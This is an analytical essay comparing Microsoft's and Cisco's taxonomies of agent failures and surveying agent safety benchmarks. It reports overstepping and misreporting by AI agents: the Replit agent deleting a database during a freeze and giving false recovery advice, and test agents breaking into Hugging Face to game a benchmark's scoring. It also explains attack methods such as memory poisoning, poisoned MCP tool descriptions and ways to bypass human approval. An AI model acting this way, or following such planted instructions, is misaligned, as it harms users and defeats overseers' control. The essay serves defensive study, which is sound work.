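Microsoft keeps a list of agent failures that it can check against its own products. Its AI Red Team tries to make AI systems fail so that the company can fix them. The team published the first version of the list in April 2025 and announced a second in June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents.

### Twenty-seven ways to fail

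Bryan, Severi and colleagues set out the first version of the list in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. They interviewed outside developers who build agents, and worked with groups across Microsoft on existing designs and ones they expected to see. They also tested agents and reviewed code and threat models. Microsoft later called this version "largely forward-looking".

The list has 27 entries, divided in two ways:

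| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6, such as agent impersonation | 4, such as an organisation forgetting how to do its own work |
| Existing | 10, such as memory poisoning | 7, such as hallucinations |

A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure typically harms users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

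The security and safety categories overlap. In one of the safety examples, an agent asks a user for permission to send an e-mail without saying who will receive it or what it contains. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who shouldn't have it. Bryan and colleagues define such a loss of confidentiality as a security failure. They also list "excessive agency" under security, though it needs no attacker. In their example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee. The office assistant's split invoice fits this entry fairly well, since the assistant also went further than anyone expected. A firm with separate security and safety teams would need both to look for such cases.

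Bryan and colleagues also list eight possible effects of failures, including user harm, denial of service and "agent action abuse". Separating effects from failures is a good idea, but the result isn't very informative. All six novel security failures have the same six effects, so knowing which failure occurred doesn't help a firm predict the damage.

### One poisoned e-mail

The paper includes an experiment on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory and the agent follows it later. The researchers built an e-mail assistant on GPT-4o that could decide what to remember. The attack was a single message that arrived before all the others. Most of the sample message is an ordinary question about missing documentation, but one paragraph is a request to remember to "quietly forward" future replies about code to an outside address.

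The assistant then received 30 test e-mails, ten of which needed a reply and concerned the company's internal code. The attack succeeded in 4 of those 10. In the others, the assistant replied without checking its memory. When the researchers changed its standing instructions to tell it to search its memory before responding to any e-mail, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%.

An instruction that many developers would consider an improvement roughly doubled the attack's success rate. The test used only ten e-mails, and a result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. But the explanation for the increase is convincing, because the researchers could see that the assistant now checked its memory every time.

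The attack was much harder to notice when the planted instruction included the word "quietly". When it simply asked the assistant to forward e-mails, the assistant often mentioned this in its reply. The assistant also handled unrelated e-mails correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

In the sample message, the sender and recipient have addresses at the same company. An assistant might be warier of a stranger, so the figures may be too high for the fraudster who writes to the office assistant from outside the company.

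### Why Microsoft revised the list

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the new version, three of which concern technology. First, OpenClaw spread faster than security teams could prepare for. An audit soon after its launch in January 2026 found 512 vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. Second, MCP became widespread, and in 2025 the public catalogue of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into everyday products, and the first version had no category for them.

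The fourth reason is the year of red teaming, a different kind of evidence because it can show that the old list was wrong as well as incomplete.

### The seven new categories

| New category | What happens | Closest earlier entry | What mainly produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plug-in or prompt template, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Tool compromise | New technology |
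| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, without fully taking over the agent | Agent compromise | Finer distinction |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to a coordinating agent that doesn't check | Agent impersonation | Finer distinction |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent | Cross-domain prompt injection | New technology |
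| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a session biases later steps without triggering a safety control at any one step | Memory poisoning | New observation |
| MCP/plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the protocol, for instance through a poisoned tool description or a server that overrides another server's instructions | Tool compromise | New technology |
| Capability/architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its standing instructions, or the rules for when it asks permission | None | New observation |

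(Microsoft doesn't sort the categories by origin, so the last two columns are partly a matter of judgement.)

The case for a finer distinction is clearest for goal hijacking. Microsoft explains that the old entry for agent compromise didn't sufficiently separate how an attacker gets control from what the attacker wants the agent to pursue. Inter-agent trust escalation is similarly distinct from the old entry on impersonation, because it involves an agent already in the system claiming powers it doesn't have, rather than an attacker adding a new agent that poses as an existing one.

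The visual attack overlaps with an entry in the first version, although Microsoft says it has no meaningful precedent there. That entry, on cross-domain prompt injection (the company's term for indirect prompt injection), covered any data source an agent takes in, which would include a screen. The separate category is still useful because a filter that reads only text will miss an instruction inside an image.

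Capability disclosure is an example of a minor fault in a chatbot that can become serious in an agent. If a chatbot reveals its standing instructions, the damage is mostly to the company's reputation. But if the office assistant reveals that it can make single payments of up to £5,000, the fraudster can ask for £4,900 to stay under the limit.

Six of the seven descriptions involve an attacker or a compromised component, and Microsoft treats the seventh, disclosure, mainly as something that helps attackers. Red teamers play attackers, so they can be expected to find attacks. They are unlikely to discover that a firm's staff have forgotten how to keep the accounts, which is one of the safety failures in the first version. If red teaming remains the main evidence for revisions, the security half of the list will probably keep growing faster than the safety half, regardless of which failures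 occur in the firms that use agents.

### What the testers found, and how often

The failure testers exploited most consistently was human-in-the-loop bypass, which means getting around the step where a person approves an action. Microsoft reports it at "very high frequency" and describes three methods. Testers sent people repeated requests until they were worn down and approved without reading. They took advantage of agents that asked for approval only some of the time. They also broke a harmful action into steps that seemed too minor to need review. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

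Cross-domain prompt injection and memory poisoning were the next most common, at "high frequency", and testers often combined them. One successful injection could plant an instruction that the agent carried into later sessions, much as in the 2025 experiment. Session context contamination was very effective and hard to detect. Capability disclosure helped testers carry out many of the most damaging attacks, and they could often get it just by asking the agent.

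Microsoft gives no counts for any of this, and it doesn't report how many agents the team tested, how many had an approval step, or how many attempts the testers made. It does give exact figures for the flaws that others found in OpenClaw and MCP.

The missing denominator makes "very high frequency" hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers made 400 attempts to bypass the approval step across 20 agents and succeeded once on each of 18. The success rate is 90% per agent but 4.5% per attempt, and "very high frequency" could describe the first figure but hardly the second. Suppose they also tried memory poisoning on only five agents and succeeded on all five. Bypass would still be the more frequent finding, with 18 agents compared to five, even though memory poisoning worked on every agent they tried it on.

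The findings show that these attacks work on some deployed agents, and that a firm shouldn't treat an approval step as a reliable defence without testing it. They don't measure how likely the firm's own agent is to fail. The ranking is also uncertain, because it may reflect which attacks the testers preferred.

### Which predictions failed?

Microsoft says the year of red teaming confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that the team hadn't anticipated. Unfortunately, the announcement only gives firms more to test and doesn't name any of the falsified predictions, which would help them decide what to stop worrying about.

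It is also hard to guess which predictions failed. Most entries in the first version claim only that a failure can happen, and a year without seeing that failure wouldn't disprove the claim. A claim about importance is easier to test. Bryan and colleagues called cross-domain prompt injection "potentially the most significant failure mode", but testers exploited human-in-the-loop bypass more consistently. That hardly falsifies the claim, because the most significant failure needn't be the most common one, and Microsoft still describes prompt injection as the most reliable way for an attacker to get in.

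The confirmed predictions are easier to find. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a news article from the month after the first release, Bryan named agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning as the more immediate problems. The last three are the ones the 2026 findings describe as frequent. The forecast looks good, but the same team ran the tests, and people tend to look hardest for what they expect to find.

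The first version classed all three frequent failures as "existing". None of the ten "novel" failures appears in Microsoft's summary of what testers found. According to the first version, the six novel security failures would occur mainly in systems with several agents. These failures may be rare, or the team may have tested few such systems. Knowing how many the team tested would help decide between these explanations.

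### One tool description, three categories

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft's incident-response team warned that attackers can manipulate the descriptions agents read before using an MCP tool, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026).

In Microsoft's example, a developer updates an MCP server that a firm's agent already uses. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but its description now contains a hidden instruction. It tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with its next call to the tool, supposedly to help detect fraud. In some configurations, a changed description doesn't require new approval, so the agent follows the hidden instruction.

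When an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in an MCP server's tool description, the failure is a supply chain compromise if the server belongs to a third party, because an outside component brought in the instruction. It is also MCP abuse, which explicitly includes poisoned tool descriptions. And it looks like goal hijacking, since the agent now works for the attacker while appearing to do its job. All three categories fit because supply chain compromise describes the attack's route, MCP abuse its mechanism and goal hijacking its effect.

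Goal hijacking is the least certain of the three, because the agent still does what its user asked while also stealing the invoice data. In the first version's list of effects, this would be "agent action abuse", where the agent carries out the attacker's intent as well as the original one. A description that made the office assistant pay the fraudster instead of the supplier would be a clearer case of goal hijacking.

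The overlap does little harm when a firm is looking for weak points, because each category suggests a different defence. For the supply chain, the firm might keep each outside tool at a fixed version and review any change. For MCP, it might scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions, and for goals, it might compare the agent's actions with the user's request.

This overlap causes problems when people count failures by category. A firm that tests only this attack could claim to have covered three of the seven new categories. Two red teams could also run the same attack and report it under different categories, so that one finds MCP abuse is common and the other finds goal hijacking is common. Separate axes, like AgentDoG's, would prevent this. Microsoft already had part of that solution because it listed effects separately from failures. But when it noticed that agent compromise mixed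 up the attacker's method and objective, it added the objective to the list of failures as another category.

Another option is to write rules for applying each category. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) does this with OWASP's Top 10 for agents, which it applies to 451 incident records, and each record can have several codes. A record counts as goal hijack if an attacker's content redirects the agent's "objective, decisions, or action path", and as a supply chain problem if a component such as an MCP server is hostile or has been tampered with. The invoice attack gets both codes. Because the goal hijack rule also covers decisions and actions, coders don't have to decide whether the agent's goal really changed. The overlaps aren't a problem for the registry because it uses the codes to index records for search, not to estimate real-world risk.

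### Optional for builders, mandatory for testers

Microsoft describes the new version as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It advises people who build agents to ask, for each category, whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about overlap, because spending a few extra minutes asking about the same poisoned description three times is better than missing it and possibly losing a firm's invoice data.

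But in the same announcement, Microsoft tells red teamers to treat all seven new categories as "mandatory coverage areas" and add them to their coverage matrix, which is a kind of checklist. Four of them (visual attacks, session context contamination, capability disclosure and goal hijacking) are also mandatory tests for any agent that touches live data or outside content. The office assistant touches both, but it works through e-mail, files and a payment tool, and a visual attack can't affect it if it never looks at a screen.

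The two pieces of advice are compatible if "mandatory" means that testers must consider every category and write down why they skipped any. Bryan and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2025 that not every failure applies to every agent. But if "mandatory" means running at least one test per category, the overlap is a problem again, because a firm could meet much of the requirement with a single poisoned description.

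Microsoft doesn't call the older categories mandatory, although they include the failure its testers exploited most, but it separately advises firms to audit their approval steps. The system should use fixed rules to decide when to ask for approval, and write the request from the actual tool calls, not from the agent's account of them. It should also break a compound action into its parts before asking. This would reveal a transfer hidden inside a longer task, but it wouldn't help with the split invoice, because detecting that requires adding up the two payments. Microsoft similarly says that gradual escalation can be detected only by analysing the whole session, which most of the systems its team tested couldn't do.

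## Cisco's taxonomy: two attack types merged and a class added for failures without an attacker

Nearly all of Microsoft's seven new categories describe attacks. When Cisco revised its own taxonomy a few months later, it merged two kinds of attack that it considered too hard to tell apart and added a class for agents that go wrong when nobody is attacking them.

### Four levels

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, describe the first version, from December 2025. It has four levels, and three of them carry numbered codes:

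| Level | What it records | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the attacker wants | 19 | OB-001, goal hijacking |
| Technique | How the attacker goes about it | 40 | AITech-1.2, indirect prompt injection |
| Subtechnique | A variant of the technique | 112 | AISubtech-1.2.2, obfuscation |
| Procedure | The exact steps and tools | Not counted | Writing the instruction in Base64 code |

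Chang and colleagues left procedures out of the count because there are too many and they change too fast. The subtechniques include 25 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and unauthorised medical advice, which can occur without an attack. Separate lists of 14 MCP threats and 22 supply-chain threats refer back to the same codes.

Chang and colleagues call the taxonomy a "living framework" and say it can extend to humanoid robots, wearable devices and sensors. Adding a subtechnique is easy because it can take the next free number without renumbering the others. The tree is less flexible because each technique has only one parent. For example, detection evasion is listed under supply chain compromise, although they write that it helps with nearly all the other objectives. A firm that tests one objective at a time could easily forget to consider it under the other 18.

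Cisco also compared its taxonomy with those of MITRE, NIST, OWASP and the AI industry on seven dimensions. It gave its own taxonomy a "yes" on all seven and gave each of the others at most one. The seven dimensions didn't include failure without an attacker. A new robot or sensor fits a scheme built on what attackers want, but the office assistant's split invoice doesn't, because everyone involved only wanted to pay the supplier.

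### Merging prompt injection and jailbreaking

In the first version, goal hijacking (OB-001) covered prompt injection, and jailbreaking (OB-002) was a separate objective. Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop its safety rules, such as by asking it to play a character who has none. The two overlap when the user is the attacker. If a temporary worker tells the office's AI assistant that it now works privately for the finance director and must show the payroll file, the worker is both trying to override the firm's instructions and using role play to get around a rule.

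Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, published about nine months after the first version, argues that five researchers would probably disagree about which of these two categories the hardest attacks belong in. Detectors trained to separate such similar categories then learn from poor labels. The prediction about researchers is plausible, but Cisco gives no figure for how often its own annotators disagreed.

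Goal hijacking now covers both kinds of attack, but the techniques under it still differ in details such as where the input came from. Some of the disagreement may therefore move to the choice of technique. That choice should be easier, though, because the trajectory usually shows whether a sentence came from the user or from a document.

Merging categories can raise a detector's score without improving the detector. Suppose a hypothetical detector is tested on 100 prompt injections and 100 jailbreaks. It flags 180 of them but gives 40 of those the wrong label. Its accuracy is 70% (140 of 200) under the old categories and 90% (180 of 200) under the merged one. The 90% figure is more useful to a firm that only wants to block attacks, but it shouldn't be compared with earlier scores measured under the old categories.

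### Three ways to fail without an attacker

The new objective is called Agentic Autonomy Failures. It has eight subtechniques under three techniques:

| Technique | What the agent does | How this might look in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Exceeds its authority, for instance by skipping an approval | Pays an invoice that the clerk had put on hold |
| Goal drift | Adds unauthorised work, swaps its goal for another, or erodes its own limits over a long session | Starts renegotiating terms with suppliers when its task is to pay them |
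| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success, works around a check, or takes a forbidden shortcut | Marks every invoice as paid to clear the list |

The split invoice did not fit well in DoomArena or VERA, but it fits excessive agency if the £5,000 cap is a limit on the assistant's authority. It also resembles reward hacking, because the assistant worked around a check. However, the supplier was actually paid, so the assistant did not merely appear to succeed.

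Cisco gave the new objective the number that jailbreaking had vacated. OB-002 meant jailbreaking in 2025 and now means failures without an attacker, and AITech-2.1 has changed from jailbreaking to excessive agency. A firm that searches its incident records for AITech-2.1 will find incidents in which users attacked the agent mixed with incidents that had no attacker. Numbering the new objective OB-020 would have prevented this. Chang and colleagues also use OB-002 for data theft in one passage of the first report. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, an overview page, describes the whole taxonomy as organised by attacker objective, which doesn't fit the new class.

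### When nobody can find the cause

Cisco separates goal drift, the new class, from goal hijacking by asking whether there was an "identifiable external instruction". The failure is goal hijacking if a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, and goal drift if the agent took up a materially different goal without any such instruction. The distinction matters in practice because a filter on incoming e-mail may stop goal hijacking but does nothing about goal drift.

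Now suppose the office assistant has been paying one supplier ahead of all the others for a month. Its memory contains a note to give this supplier priority, but no record of where the note came from. The supplier may have hidden an instruction in an e-mail that the clerk has since deleted, or the assistant may have written the note after reading several polite reminders. Nobody can identify an instruction, so under Cisco's wording this is goal drift.

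That verdict depends on the firm's records as much as on the agent. Two hypothetical firms each have 100 such incidents, 60 of them caused by hidden instructions. The first firm keeps good logs and finds the instruction in 80% of those 60 cases, so it records 48 hijackings and 52 cases of drift. The second finds it in only 30%, so it records 18 hijackings and 82 cases of drift. The second firm would conclude that its main problem is the model, even though most of its incidents were attacks. An attacker who hides the instruction well enough can also cause the incident to be recorded as drift.

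A third label for incidents whose cause nobody has established would solve most of this problem. The NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident has a similar weakness, because it also depends on showing that no adversary directed the agent.

### Constitutions

To settle hard cases, Cisco writes a long specification, which it calls a constitution, for each category. It admits that until now people have decided what belongs in many categories, including its own, by the principle "I know it when I see it", a judge's phrase from a 1964 US Supreme Court case.

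*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a constitution for harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. It specifies what must be present (a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour), how cautious to be in doubtful cases and where neighbouring categories begin, and it gives worked examples of what does and doesn't count as harassment. A language model reads the whole document every time it labels a conversation. When models from different companies disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

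Each conversation gets one label for whether the user intended harm and another for whether harmful material appeared. If the temporary worker asks for the payroll file and the assistant refuses, the labels record harmful intent but no harmful content. If a poisoned document makes the assistant reveal the file to an honest clerk, the labels are reversed.

The constitutions for the three new techniques apply to the whole trajectory and include rules about recovery. If the assistant sends the first £4,000 payment, then recognises that it is evading the cap and cancels the payment, the brief deviation counts as self-correction. If the clerk stops the second payment, that doesn't count as self-correction, because a person intervened. If the bank returns both payments and the firm verifies this, the outcome label may be removed, but the breach of authority stays in the audit record. These rules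 seem right, because without them an agent would look safer just because people kept catching its mistakes.

### The agreement figures cover other categories

Berlin and Swanda tested constitutions for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. In one experiment, three people and three language models read the same constitution and judged the intent behind 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The figures are split verdicts per 1,000 conversations:

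| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |

The difference is about two conversations for harassment, but it is large for non-violent crime, where the people had about 118 split verdicts and the models had 33. But one misunderstanding may explain much of this gap. Berlin and Swanda describe about 100 cases like a request to download a copyrighted film for free, which three of four annotators didn't flag even though the constitution lists piracy. Telling the annotators that piracy counts might have removed most of those disagreements.

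Cisco's headline figure is a 57-fold reduction in disagreement between models. It matches a single comparison on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Two models gave different labels for harassing intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 when given the constitution. For hateful content, the disagreement between another pair fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000. Cisco quotes the 57-fold figure in a post about detecting attacks in several languages, without mentioning that the experiments covered three categories.

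Rare categories also make agreement look better than it is. Berlin and Swanda put the base rate of harassment at 0.88%, so two models that never flagged anything would agree perfectly. The usual correction is the kappa statistic,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Berlin and Swanda report raw disagreement instead.

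Models can give matching labels even when the definition they apply is bad. The first constitution for harassment excluded political criticism of public figures, and labelling based on it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench, including requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. Amendments reduced the share missed to 48%.

Cisco's announcement gives no figures for annotator agreement on excessive agency, goal drift or reward hacking, and Berlin and Swanda tested only content moderation. A similar study for agents would not need to be large. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, three people judged whether an injection had changed what an agent did in 219 cases, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.851). They had an easier task than Cisco's annotators would, because they knew there was an injection and only had to judge its effect.

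### The database deleted in July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent changes. It then told Lemkin that the usual way of restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it.

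Cisco classifies this as excessive agency because the agent exceeded its authority and ignored a stop condition without any attacker being involved. Other accounts suggest other techniques. In Sotiropoulos's account for OWASP, the agent had invented a maintenance task for itself, which is closer to goal drift. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's complaint that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, which sounds like reward hacking. The agent said it had panicked at empty query results, but this is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done.

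Lemkin restored the data, so under the recovery rules the agent did not correct itself. If the restoration was complete, the outcome label may be dropped, but the breach of the freeze stays on record. The false advice about recovery could have led Lemkin to lose the data, but it doesn't fit any of the three new techniques well. It belongs with hallucinations and misinformation, elsewhere in the taxonomy.

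### The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed the agents, which were running with reduced safeguards on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Cisco assigns two techniques to this incident: reward hacking, which describes what the agents were trying to achieve, and excessive agency, which describes the limits they broke. It needs both because an agent can game a score without leaving its test environment, or the reverse. If only one label were allowed, as on each of AgentDoG's axes, the statistics could omit one of these facts.

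The first label, reward hacking, also fits both explanations of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI said in July that the agents were after the benchmark's solutions. In August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce answers and mainly aimed to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

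The test for an external instruction is harder to apply. Forlini reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them took part in the attack. If an agent joined because another agent told it to, the instruction was external to that agent, and the failure was goal hijacking. The first version of Cisco's taxonomy had subtechniques for prompt injection between agents. There is clearly no external instruction only if the whole group counts as one agent, and Cisco's announcement doesn't specify whether to apply the test to each agent or to the group.

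METR's analysis gives Cisco's classification some support. Judging from the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was curiosity about the scoring system and how to trick it. But the analysis is uncertain. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm this. If investigators with about 1,300 transcripts are left with this uncertainty, a small firm with a partial log will often be unable to identify the cause.

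### PropensityBench: the agent as the threat

Both incidents are single cases, so they can't show how readily agents break rules. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) try to measure this in *PropensityBench*. In their November 2025 threat model, the threat actor is the agent itself. They assume it is competent and not malicious, but may break a rule if that is the quickest way to finish its task. The assets to protect are the rules and boundaries.

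Every scenario gives the agent two tools that supposedly achieve the same result, a safe one and a forbidden one. The instructions explain the harm that the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent is told that the system behind the tool caused it, not the way the agent made the call. If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. The messages use one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, a chance to gain power, a threat to the agent's survival, or hints about whether anyone is watching. The tools only simulate dangerous abilities, so nothing harmful happens.

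In an office version, the assistant might have a normal payment tool that keeps failing and another that doesn't enforce the £5,000 cap. The director then writes repeatedly that the supplier will stop deliveries tonight.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources without permission). Each scenario appears once with each kind of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. Of the four models Sehwag and colleagues highlight, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing the forbidden tool, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. All four chose it more often under high pressure than under none.

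OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the forbidden tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless one, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent will avoid a dangerous tool just because the instructions describe the danger.

The scores don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The safe route never succeeds, so an agent can finish only by breaking the rule, and it gets many chances to do so. An agent with a 12% chance of giving in after each message, independently of the others, would give in at some point during twelve messages with probability

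$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{12} \approx 0.78.$$

A real firm might send one urgent message, or a person might step in after the second error. The scores are better suited to comparing models, or one model under different conditions, as with the tool names.

PropensityBench also exposes an ambiguity in Cisco's test. Cisco describes the distinction as between an agent that drifted on its own and one that something pushed. In these scenarios, somebody pushes the agent hard but never tells it to use the forbidden tool. This is excessive agency under Cisco's wording about instructions, but it looks more like goal hijacking under the wording about pushing. The first reading seems better, since a director who demands a quick payment hasn't authorised anyone to ignore the cap.

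### Three organisations, one term

Microsoft, Cisco and OWASP all use "goal hijacking" or something close to it, but define it differently. Microsoft requires the agent's final goal to change, while Cisco requires the new direction to come from outside. OWASP's entry can be read in more than one way. Under the Agent Incident Registry's rule, it requires an attacker's content. *Agent Risk Taxonomy*, from the security vendor Enkrypt AI, links goal misalignment (including reward hacking) and gradual policy drift to OWASP's entries for both goal hijack and rogue agents.

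| Case | Microsoft | Cisco, 2025 | Cisco, 2026 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant work for a fraudster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden instruction makes it leak one file and then carry on with its task | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user talks it out of its safety rules | Probably not | No | Yes | Unclear |
| It drifts from its goal with no instruction | No | No | No | Depends on the reader |

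(Some of these verdicts are a matter of judgement.)

Two definitions of goal hijacking can give the same total while covering different incidents. Suppose a firm has ten hidden-instruction attacks, five jailbreaks and five cases of drift. Cisco's 2026 definition gives 15 cases of goal hijacking by including the hidden-instruction attacks and the jailbreaks but excluding drift. Enkrypt AI's reading of OWASP also gives 15 if jailbreaks don't count, because it includes the hidden-instruction attacks and the cases of drift.

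## Forty agent safety benchmarks compared

Benchmarks define failure differently too, so two tests of the same risk can give different results for the same agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) sorted 40 benchmarks by the risks they cover and the methods they use. It also found no sign that four benchmarks rank the same models in the same order of safety. The survey is useful, but the ranking result is doubtful because one of the four sets of scores may be reversed.

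### Ten risks

Li and colleagues searched academic databases and conference proceedings between January and March 2026. They included a benchmark if it tested agents that can act, explicitly measured safety, security or alignment, and gave enough detail for others to repeat the test. Only two of the 40 benchmarks date from 2023, and 17 had been peer-reviewed. They kept five related works separate from the 40, such as R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise risks in the records of other agents.

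For each benchmark, they marked each of ten risks as a main focus, a partial focus or absent:

| Risk | Example | Benchmarks with this as a main focus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | A user asks for a phishing campaign | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | A doctored e-mail redirects the agent | 5 |
| Tool misuse | The agent pays the wrong account by mistake | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | The agent reaches its target by breaking an unstated limit | 4 |
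| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude or leak data to one another | 9 |
| Memory and state | Someone plants a false entry in the agent's memory | 7 |
| Environment | A household robot causes a fire | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | The agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | The agent sends personal data to the wrong person | 6 |
| Robustness | The agent acts safely or not depending on how a request is worded | 0 |

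(The counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one main focus.)

The office assistant's split invoice finally has an obvious place, under goal misalignment. Robustness is the only empty category, though seven benchmarks touch on it. The selection rules may be part of the reason. Suppose a test words the same request to pay an invoice in five different ways and checks whether the assistant pays the right amount each time. Its makers might call this a reliability test, which would exclude it because a benchmark must explicitly measure safety. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* does something similar. It scores 15 agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety, and finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

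### Six choices of method

Li and colleagues also classified each benchmark on six axes, which describe how it tests for a risk:

| Axis | How the 40 benchmarks divide |
|---|---|
| Where the pressure comes from | The environment 13, other agents 9, the task's incentives 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| How realistic the environment is | Sandbox 34, real software in containers 4, live systems 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
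| What the agent can do | Use a fixed set of tools 26, use an open set of tools 7, plan with lasting memory 6, only write text 1 |
| Who or what scores the result | Fixed rules 28, a language model 7, a mixture 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
| What counts as unsafe | A single action 16, a pattern of behaviour 11, an outcome 10, a disposition 3 |
| Whether the benchmark measures usefulness | Safety only 24, both separately 12, one joint score 3, wrongful refusals 1 |

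These choices can change how a single run is scored. If the office assistant reads a doctored e-mail, calls the payment tool and then tells the clerk that it won't make the transfer, a test that checks for the tool call will record a successful attack, but one that checks the bank balance may not. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examines this in Agent Security Bench, one of the 40, which counts a harmful tool call as a successful attack even if the agent also refuses. Between 5% and 28% of the attacks that the benchmark counts as successful include a refusal. Counting them is right if the call itself does the damage, as a transfer would, but less clearly right if the agent only prepared a draft.

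The attacker's goal matters at least as much. In *On Task, Off Track*, attacks with fixed goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.8% of AgentDojo cases at the first try. When the attacker aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, the rate was 13.7% at the first try and 32.4% within three. A firm that saw only the 0.8% figure might wrongly conclude that prompt injection had been solved.

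Failure rates also depend on how an attack reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat, but higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. The agent's environment can matter even more. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a software vendor's article, quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. With a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

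### What the counts leave out

Most of the 40 benchmarks put an agent with a fixed set of tools in a sandbox. This is sensible for safety and cost, but it provides little evidence about an agent that can write its own programs or install new tools. Twenty-four benchmarks measure only safety, so an agent that refuses everything could get a perfect score. Six test the agent's own tendencies. One of these, PropensityBench, tempts agents with a forbidden tool.

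Li and colleagues argue that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They compare a 23.9% failure rate in ToolEmu, where GPT-4 imitates the tools, with unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of safety-vulnerable tasks in OpenAgentSafety, which uses real software. But 23.9% is the rate for ToolEmu's safest agent, and the two benchmarks use different tasks. To show that realism caused the difference, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

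The survey is more convincing when it compares benchmarks within a category. Seven benchmarks cover memory. Six are devoted to it, and the seventh, Agent Security Bench, also covers other attacks. All six use hostile material from the environment, run in a sandbox and check for individual unsafe actions, so memory may be less well covered than the count suggests. In AgentPoison, attackers succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of an agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA, attackers planted false memories just by sending the agent ordinary-looking queries. PoisonedRAG and SafeRAG test systems that look up documents to answer questions, rather than agents that take actions.

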